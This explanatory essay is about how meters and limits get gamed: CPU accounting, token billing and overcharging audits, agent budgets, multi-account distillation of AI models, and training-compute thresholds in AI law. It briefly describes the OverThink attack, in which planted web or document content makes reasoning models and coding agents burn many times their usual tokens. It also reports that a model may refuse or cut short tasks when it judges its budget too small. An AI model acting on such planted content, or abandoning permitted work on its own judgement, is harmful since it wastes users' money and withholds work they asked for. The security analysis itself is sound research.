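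Heimbach and Babel see their measurements as a basis for metering several resources separately. With a separate cap on storage reads, nobody could use a block's entire allowance on them. The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends treating gas charges as estimates that need regular measurement. But programmers write software with the existing charges in mind, and Buterin warned in 2016 that raising them could break programs already in use.

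### Processor time between samples

The gas meter counts every instruction but may charge the wrong amount. Many operating systems, by contrast, measured processor time only at intervals. Every 1 to 15 milliseconds, a clock interrupted the processor, and the system attributed the whole interval to whichever program was running at that instant. This works well if programs don't time their activity to the clock, because a program that runs a third of the time will then be running at about a third of the interrupts.

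*Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) showed that, on some systems, a program without administrator rights could take most of the processor's time yet be recorded as using none, by timing its activity to the clock. The system charged the missing time to other programs or to nobody. The error also raised the program's priority, because operating systems favour programs that appear to have used the processor least.

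Tsafrir and colleagues examined seven combinations of operating system and scheduler, the component that decides which program runs next, and found six vulnerable. Mac OS X was immune by luck, because it had no regular clock interrupt and so couldn't use sampling. Solaris and Windows XP kept accurate records of processor time, but their schedulers used sampled figures instead.

The fix measured elapsed time whenever the processor switched from one program to another. Measuring at every request to the operating system would have made a short request take 20 to 47 percent longer on the test machine. Measuring only at switches slowed the scheduling step by about 5 percent, and the change to Linux took a few dozen lines of code.

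In the version of Linux that Tsafrir and colleagues tested, a program that sought 80 percent of the processor still got it even with accurate measurement, because the scheduler let programs exceed their allowance if they paused often. It treated pauses as a sign that a person was using the program, as with a game or a video player. When the researchers removed this exemption, two competing programs shared the processor equally, but real video players also lost their special treatment. The researchers suggested that a system could identify such programs more safely by tracking what the user interacts with.

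The researchers suspected that other meters with predictable timing had the same weakness, such as a storage service that billed for the space in use at a daily snapshot. Sampling at random moments would be harder to anticipate, but they thought it more complex and resource-intensive than recording the elapsed time.

### Why one text has several token counts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A tokenizer divides text into these tokens using a fixed vocabulary. "Damascus" counts as one token for a model whose vocabulary contains the whole word, but as two for a model whose tokenizer splits it into "Dam" and "ascus".

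A developer can therefore change the count by changing the tokenizer. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it said that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. At that ratio, a limit of 100,000 tokens allows only as much text as about 74,000 tokens did before. The price per token stayed the same, but Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found that costs rose by 12 to 27 percent, except for short prompts, when customers of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, moved to the new version. This change in the count is drift, since nobody changed the tokenizer to get around a limit.

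Even with one tokenizer, the same text can have several token counts. A model that can write "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus" can usually also build it from shorter tokens. The model normally uses the longer ones, but a customer who sees only the word can't tell how many tokens the model generated.

### The incentive to overstate a count

Most companies that sell access to language models charge a fixed price per token and report the number of tokens themselves. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses the incentive this creates. The provider's revenue rises with the reported count, even if the text the customer values stays the same. For example, a provider that reports four tokens for "Damascus" when the model generated two earns twice as much for the same word.

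One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose the probability with which the model chose each token, so that customers could challenge an implausible count. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the highest plausible count is then computationally hard in general, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding it. The researchers tested a simple way of doing so on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, using several small open models. For one model, the provider could overcharge by 11.2 percent without reporting anything implausible. The figure fell to 1.8 percent under stricter rules against unlikely tokens, and to 0.28 percent under the strictest rules tested. All these figures come from settings that make a model's word choice unusually varied, so they are probably too high for routine use.

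Their preferred remedy is to charge by the character. "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it into tokens, so the provider would gain nothing by misreporting the token count. They prove that if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only charging by character completely removes the incentive to misreport. The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from one answer to the next. The remedy also requires customers to see the text, but they do not see most of what a reasoning model writes.

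A second paper, by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, proposes a statistical test for an outside auditor. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this from the reported number. The difference E changes a running score M, which starts at 1:

new M = old M × (1 + λE),

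where λ sets how strongly each answer counts. An honest provider's differences average zero, so its score has no tendency to rise. If the auditor raises the alarm when M passes 20, the chance of ever accusing an honest provider is at most 1 in 20. In experiments, the test caught dishonest reporting after fewer than about 70 answers. The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, though, which providers of closed models may refuse to give unless a law requires it.

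### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers often hide these steps, partly to stop competitors from copying the model, but still charge for them. The hidden steps can be more than ten times as long as the answer, so a customer may be unable to check most of the bill.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that keeps the reasoning secret. The provider gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to a numerical summary of every hidden token, and can't change the summaries later without detection. The auditor then samples parts of the reasoning and checks whether they are relevant to the answer. The audit detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts in tests on medical, coding, mathematical and general problems. When only a tenth of the tokens were forged, it detected 40.1 percent.

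Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, trained a model to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer alone. In one set of tests, 63.81 percent of the estimates were within 33 percent of the true length. These estimates are too imprecise to reveal a 20 percent overcharge on a single answer. Errors can partly cancel out over many answers, so the method is better suited to checking a customer's total bill. It also requires the provider to supply examples of its models' reasoning for training.

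In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both of these audits and the statistical one. They found that a dishonest provider could pass all three, because each relies on evidence that the provider supplies. They call for evidence from outside the provider's control, such as a third party's rerun of the request.

These papers show that companies have an incentive to overcharge and that customers would struggle to notice, but none shows that a company has done so. A large provider has a reputation to lose and many employees who could reveal a fraud, so by cheating it would risk losses beyond the cost of the computation.

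An accurate count can still include useless work. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes between reporting tokens that do not exist and padding the reasoning with content that does not improve the answer. A provider can pad even if it publishes the reasoning in full, so an auditor would have to judge whether each step was worth paying for.

Outsiders can also cause useless work. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied models that consult web pages, documents or code that an adversary may have altered. They planted material designed to make a model reason at needless length while still answering correctly. The number of reasoning tokens rose by factors of up to 12, 13 and 46 on three standard sets of questions, and by a factor of up to 17 in tests with coding agents. Newer models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as earlier ones, which increased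 the potential cost. The defences they tried had mixed results.

The meter works correctly in these cases, so better auditing wouldn't help. A cap on tokens would limit the bill, but it would also give the adversary a way to stop legitimate work. If a question normally takes 1,000 reasoning tokens and the cap is 20,000, an attack that multiplies token use by 46 would reach the cap before the model could answer.

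### Budgets for AI agents

An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, so developers offer budgets for whole tasks. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget that appears to the model as a running countdown. It covers the model's reasoning, output, tool calls and the results of those calls. Anthropic calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. A separate setting strictly limits the output of each request.

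Even if no one distorts the meter, tokens can reasonably be counted in more than one way. An agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with every request. In Anthropic's example, three requests contain about 20,800 input tokens, but the budget falls by 19,000 because it counts each new message only once and also includes the final report. A developer who adds up the requests will get a different number from the one shown to the model.

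Anthropic warns that a model may also refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop early if it sees that its token budget is clearly too small. It advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks normally use and to start with a budget that 99 percent of them would stay within. Such a budget catches runaway tasks but leaves plenty of tokens for a typical one.

Anthropic also offers an enforced cap in dollars. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates it on an agent that researches a market and writes a report. The software adds up the cost of the model's tokens at list price and pauses the agent when the total reaches the cap. It checks only between requests, so the last request can push the total over the cap. With a cap of 10 cents, the agent had spent 12 cents when it stopped, after 11 tool calls and less than 14 seconds of activity, and had not yet written anything. After Avilla raised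 the cap to $5, the agent finished the job for $1.83.

The overrun was only 2 cents, but its size depends on the request, not the cap. At Opus 4.7's price of $25 per million output tokens, a request that produced 128,000 tokens would cost $3.20 for the output alone, so an owner who sets a $1 cap could spend several times that.

These budgets protect the person who pays for the model but do little to limit what the agent can do to anyone else, because the price of a tool call depends on the text that goes in and out, not on its consequences. Ten of the agent's first 11 calls were web searches. If they had been emails to customers or commands to delete files, the token cost could have been much the same. At about one cent per call, a $10 budget would allow roughly 900 such emails or deletions. Counting tool calls instead of tokens doesn't solve this, since a search and a deletion each count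 as one call, so an owner who worries about deletions needs to limit them directly.

The amount of work a budget buys also changes with each model. Kumar and colleagues note that a million output tokens cost $1.50 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and $270 with GPT-5.5 Pro. A $10 budget would buy about 6.7 million tokens from the older model and 37,000 from the newer one. The newer model can do far more with each token, so this drop doesn't mean the budget is 180 times stricter.

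The net effect is hard to predict. Opus 4.7 divides text into more tokens than its predecessor and reasons longer at high settings, but Anthropic reports that it used tokens more efficiently on an internal coding test. OpenRouter's customers still paid more for their own work. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's test measures tokens against success on a fixed set of tasks, while the OpenRouter result measures spending on whatever customers chose to do. Neither shows how fast agents in general are getting more done per dollar. If a new model needs half as many tokens for a task, an unchanged budget allows twice as many tasks, including harmful ones. An owner who wants the budget to keep allowing the same amount of work has to measure token use again after every upgrade, much as Ethereum's developers have to measure gas.

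Most of these limits also apply to one run at a time. Avilla describes the dollar cap as a control on a single session, to be used alongside organisation-wide spending limits. Docker explains that its software for running agents gives each new session a fresh budget, and that restarting the server resets the counters even if the old conversation continues. An owner with 100 sessions capped at $5 each has therefore agreed to spend up to $500, plus any overruns.

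## Limits on the number of calls per account

An online service that limits calls per account often can't tell whether 100 accounts belong to 100 customers or to one, whereas an owner who opens 100 sessions knows that they all belong to one person.

Companies that sell access to AI models limit how many requests, or calls, each account can make in a minute or a day. The limit stops a faulty program from running up a large bill and slows down anyone who uses the model for spam or fraud. It also restricts how much an outsider can learn about the model by questioning it, which matters to the company because a competitor with enough of the model's answers can use them to train its own model.

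A limit of L calls per account allows n accounts to make nL calls in total. If L is 1,000 calls a day, 5,000 accounts can make 5 million calls a day. The harm from spam or copying depends on this total, which L bounds only if something else keeps n small. The total hardly matters for containing costs, as long as each account is billed for its own calls.

### Douceur's Sybil result

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined whether a network with no central authority can limit how many identities each participant holds. It considered peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do work for one another. These systems guard against a bad participant by giving the same job to several participants, but this fails if a single participant poses as all of them. Douceur called such impersonation a Sybil attack.

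In his model, each honest participant presents one identity, a dishonest participant can present many, and participants know each other only through messages. The model also assumes that every message arrives within a fixed time, which real networks don't guarantee. This assumption makes the result stronger, because false identities remain a problem even under such favorable conditions.

Without an authority, two participants can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something one participant couldn't, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer needs to solve one. But the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times the resources of that participant can therefore present ρ identities, so a server 1,000 times as powerful as the weakest laptop can pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, the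 server can pass as any number of participants, because it can finish one puzzle and then start on the next.

If a system accepts any newcomer that q accepted participants vouch for, attackers who hold q identities can add as many more as they like. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker no stronger than the weakest participant can get multiple identities accepted. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 100, this attacker can get 100 accepted.

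Douceur concluded that a system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test each other at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

An AI company has authority over its own accounts, so the theorem doesn't prove that its limits must fail. But the company still has to find out whether two customers are different people. It usually relies on phone companies, card issuers and email providers, none of which promises to give each person only one number, card or address. Douceur warned about relying on other organizations to identify people, because an unrelated change elsewhere can undermine the identification. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he offers no method for ensuring that an authority gives each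 person only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities.

### Copying models through many accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

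*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers accusing people affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same period to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. Zhipu and Xiaomi had smaller totals, and the report gave none for MiniMax and SenseTime. The new Alibaba figure is more than five times the one in the letter, although the two periods overlap by five weeks. Either the traffic grew sharply after early June or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

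For some of these campaigns, Anthropic published both the number of accounts and the number of exchanges, which gives a rough average for each account:

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba | busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Moonshot | ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |
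| Xiaomi | 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |
| Zhipu | ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 280 |

Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but lowering L could not have solved the problem. A limit low enough to stop the average account in most of these campaigns would also have stopped many paying customers, since an AI agent can make hundreds of calls in a single task.

The number of exchanges is also only a rough measure of what a copier gains. Anthropic's own research found that distillation could bring significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A copier may not even need accounts. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. If 10,000 genuine customers each stay within their limit and a reseller keeps copies of their conversations, the buyer can get up to the whole nL.

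The accused companies' side is harder to document. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba had not responded by press time to a request for comment on the June letter. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese AI. He also said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, so the dispute is about permission and false accounts.

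The figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. The company has a commercial interest in the matter and supports export controls on chips, which it says these campaigns undermine. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that in July a senior White House official said Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. If distillation contributes a lot, it also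 matters for laws that count training compute.

### The law against splitting cash deposits

US banking law faces the same problem when customers split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids this splitting, known as structuring, as well as attempting it or helping someone else do it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

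Banks also look for customers who split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), a bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions that total $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a customer designed them to evade reporting. An amount close to $10,000 isn't suspicious in itself. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* explains that banks should instead watch for customers who break up cash across several days or institutions.

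This works only because banks know who their customers are. The next section of the code requires identity checks well below the $10,000 line. Anyone who buys a cashier's check with $3,000 or more in cash must have a verified account at the bank or show identification. An AI company may know little more than a customer's email address and card number, and the card may be stolen.

Banks also send their reports to a single agency, FinCEN, which can connect deposits that would not stand out to any single bank. AI companies share technical information about suspected copying, but only voluntarily. The banking system's wider view comes with a heavy reporting burden. US banks and other institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers described by Orrick (2026), another law firm.

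Existing law may already cover much of the alleged conduct. Anthropic's customers, unlike Mango's users, agree to terms of service, and someone who opens an account under a false name has made an ordinary false statement. But a prosecutor also has to be able to reach the offender, and the accused companies are in China. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and operations in the United States, which gives the government some leverage. Uren doubts that the government will use it, because it had recently dropped plans to put more than 100 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had blacklisted no company over distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against such copying, was still a proposal in mid-November,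 when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

### Making accounts more expensive

A service can't easily make identities unique, but it can make them cost more. Somebody who wants T calls a day under a limit of L needs T/L accounts. If each account costs c to set up, the total cost is

cT/L.

Suppose a copier wants to make a million calls a day and each account is limited to 1,000. The copier needs 1,000 accounts, which cost $5,000 at $5 each. If stricter checks raise the cost of an account to $100, the copier pays $100,000. Either halving the limit or doubling the cost per account would double the copier's cost, but a lower limit hurts honest heavy users, while a higher account cost hurts honest newcomers, including people who want to make only ten calls.

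Payment requirements have the same problem that Douceur found with puzzles. Any fee that a student can afford is trivial for a large company, so the fee alone can't limit the company to a few accounts. Removing discounts and free trials helps, because resellers collect the credits that companies give to new users. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. These checks also inconvenience the legitimate users these programmes were meant to help.

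Identity checks should raise c much further, but there is now a market in accounts that pass them. Uren, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian, describes businesses that sell people in China access despite phone, card and live biometric checks, sometimes by recruiting people abroad to complete the checks in person. Customers pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Part of that discount comes from free credits, the sale of conversation logs and cheating, so it isn't a reliable measure of what an account costs to create, but it does suggest that the checks have not made access scarce.

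These checks also burden honest users. They must trust the company, or a contractor, with a copy of an identity document, and a leak could expose people who had good reasons to stay anonymous. People without suitable documents lose access. Anthropic requires verification only when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers, but its fairness depends on how often those signs are wrong. The Chinese resellers' customers include students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so an effective check also shuts out these individuals.

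### Looking at accounts together

A service can also apply one limit to a group of accounts that seem to belong together, for instance because they share a payment method or are active at the same times. 5,000 linked accounts then get L calls in total instead of 5,000 × L. But a university whose students share a network and a billing office may look much like a reseller. A group can also miss some of the accounts that belong in it. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set.

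Pattern detection identifies what the calls have in common. A request for careful data analysis is harmless on its own, but ordinary customers do not send tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such patterns and now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them, rather than banning them one at a time. Of the available responses, this is the closest to how banks look for structuring, but mistakes have harsher consequences. A bank that suspects a customer can file a report and leave the account open, whereas Anthropic blocks the requests and bans the accounts once it is confident.

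The company also has to examine what people write. Anthropic's September report describes requests from individual users who thought they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models. One was an engineer whose material contained working passwords for several large companies. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed the requests on to Claude without telling their customers. Although the relaying first exposed this material, the episode shows how much private material such an investigation can turn up.

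Some of Anthropic's other changes reduce what a copier gets from each call. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't alter the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the model's reasoning. These measures still work when n is large and require no identity documents, but honest developers also lose information and flexibility.

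Anthropic's best evidence that such measures matter comes from Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. Fable's safeguards on that subject made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One company's protection therefore depends partly on what its competitors do. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October on a bill that would give AI companies common federal guidance. The bill would not by itself show anyone how many accounts a copier holds across the industry.

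## How training compute is counted and where the count can be moved

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Several recent laws depend on this measure. Lawmakers chose it because models with more training compute have generally been more capable, and because compute is much easier to estimate than danger.

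These laws let a developer use any amount of compute, but above a threshold it has duties such as notifying a regulator, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The first version of New York's law also barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers have since removed that ban.

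### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

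The European Commission explains how it interprets the threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, and to restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

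California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text published by the California Department of Technology. Fine-tuning is further training on specially chosen data, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers.

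New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The State Senate's text uses almost the same definition as California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law very similar in scope to the other two, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois law also requires third-party audits. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes.

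### Two estimates of the same training run

Developers estimate training compute instead of counting each operation. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and its guidelines describe two such methods.

The first method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of text tokens the model processes in training. If the developer uses the same text three times, it counts three times. The 6 comes from the work per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

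Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is its utilization, the share of that peak it actually reaches. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips for 65 days, or 5.616 million seconds, and each could do 10¹⁵ operations per second but averaged 40 percent of that. The estimate is

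16,000 × 5,616,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This run is above the EU's threshold and well below California's, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model under California law.

Utilization is often the least certain of the four numbers, because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. If the developer assumed 30 percent instead of 40, the result would be 2.7 × 10²⁵. That would not change the model's legal position, because the assumed utilization would have to drop to about 11 percent to bring this run below the EU's line. But the same change from 40 to 30 percent would make a run that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ appear to have used 9 × 10²⁴, just under the line.

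If a developer estimates hardware utilization at 30 percent when it was actually 40, the true compute total is a third higher than the reported figure, slightly more than the 30 percent error the Commission allows. Even an estimate within that margin can leave it unclear whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, since a reported 9 × 10²⁴ is compatible with a true total of 1.17 × 10²⁵.

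The Commission recommends the formula based on the model only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups at a time. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer who put the total number of parameters into the formula would report ten times the actual amount.

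The count also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. If a new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text, training the same model on that text takes about 1.35 times as many operations. Both estimates would correctly show the increase, although the model would have learned from the same material.

### What belongs in the total

A formula gives the compute of one training run, but developing a model involves much more computing than that. The AI Act's preamble includes activities meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and its guidelines apply this rule to the most common cases:

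| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ line? |
|---|---|
| Original training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
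| Experiments that help only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data can change the total a great deal. Suppose the developer of the model in the example uses it to write 10¹³ tokens, then trains a smaller model with 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters on them. Training the smaller model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing the data takes about two operations per parameter of the larger model for each token, or 8 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. If the same data were publicly accessible, the operations used to write it would not count, and the total would be 3 × 10²⁴. The Commission makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text.

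Only some discarded work counts towards training compute. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. If it trains ten experimental models and throws them away, none of them counts. The Commission explains that the developer needed all 100 samples to find the best ten, whereas an experiment may contribute only "through lessons learnt by humans". This distinction is workable, but it excludes research that may have done a lot to make the final model capable. It also doesn't settle whether experiments count when an AI system, rather than a person, draws the lesson and chooses the next experiment.

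Merging has the opposite effect. If a developer averages the parameters of five models, each trained separately with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the merged model's total is 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even though each of the five was under it. The total is less clear if the five are variants of one original model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and each variant added 10²³. Counting the original once gives 8.5 × 10²⁴, but counting it with every variant gives about 4 × 10²⁵. The guidelines don't address this case. Counting the original once makes more sense, because the developer trained it only once.

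Precision, the number of digits a chip uses to store each number, doesn't affect the count, because the Commission treats all operations equally. But it can cause errors in the hardware estimate. Many chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains in 8 bits but uses the 16-bit speed will report about half the true figure. Repeated calculations can make the estimate too high, so a developer who measures everything the chips did must subtract them.

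The American definitions are much less detailed than the EU's. They cover the original run and later modifications but don't mention synthetic data, merged models or failed experiments, so the same model can have different totals under EU and California rules. They also count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point ones. Training that used integer arithmetic would therefore clearly count in California but less clearly in the EU.

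### Fine-tuning

Some techniques make a model more capable without adding much to its counted training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyses four: fine-tuning, reuse of older models, expansion of a model, and extra compute when the model answers questions. Developers use all four for ordinary commercial reasons, so a model that stays under a threshold because of them may reflect drift rather than evasion. The same gap in the law permits both.

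Pistillo and Villalobos began with Executive Order 14110, which in 2023 required US developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have taken a model below the threshold, retrained it heavily on general data, and might never have had to report the result. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was above the threshold.

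They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. All instalments would count together, so a developer could not escape by dividing the work as bank customers divide cash deposits. The figure comes from a scaling law, an observed relationship between a model's compute and its prediction error. In this one, the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. To achieve it, compute has to rise by a factor of

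0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

which is an increase of 14.4 percent.

California and New York have closed this gap more simply by counting all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no 15 percent minimum. The EU's preamble also includes fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos thought such a rule too broad, because most fine-tuning takes less than 1 percent of the original compute and regulators could not track every fine-tuned model. But small additions seldom push a model over a cumulative threshold, so the rule adds little work for the original developer. It also covers cases that their proposal would miss. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 13 percent reaches 1.02 × 10²⁶, which exceeds California's threshold, but the 15 percent rule would still count it as 9 × 10²⁵.

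Neither rule can detect a small amount of fine-tuning that has a large effect. The scaling law describes general improvement, whereas fine-tuning often aims at one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research in which further training with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute drastically improved performance on some tasks.

### Reusing and expanding older models

A developer can save compute by using an existing model to train a new one. In distillation, the existing model acts as a teacher. Kickstarting also uses a teacher, but the new model may surpass it. Reincarnation uses earlier systems to speed up reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by up to a factor of ten.

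They suggest two fixes. The first would cover every model derived from a teacher model above the threshold, regardless of the new model's own training compute. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU.

The first repair is better supported than lowering the threshold tenfold, because it doesn't depend on an exact saving. The tenfold figure is near the top of a wide range and rests partly on comparisons of model size and on experiments with game-playing agents. In the distillation experiment that the paper plots, the best models saved 60 percent of the compute, a factor of 2.5. If that were typical, a threshold lowered tenfold would cover many models much weaker than those the law was written for. It would also be harder to enforce now than when it was proposed. By the paper's count, fewer than 40 organisations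 had models above 10²⁴ at the end of 2024. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass even 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes that threshold as under review.

According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the New York law as first signed covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed that provision, and California's definition has nothing like it. The EU's guidelines expressly exclude the compute that went into the parent model.

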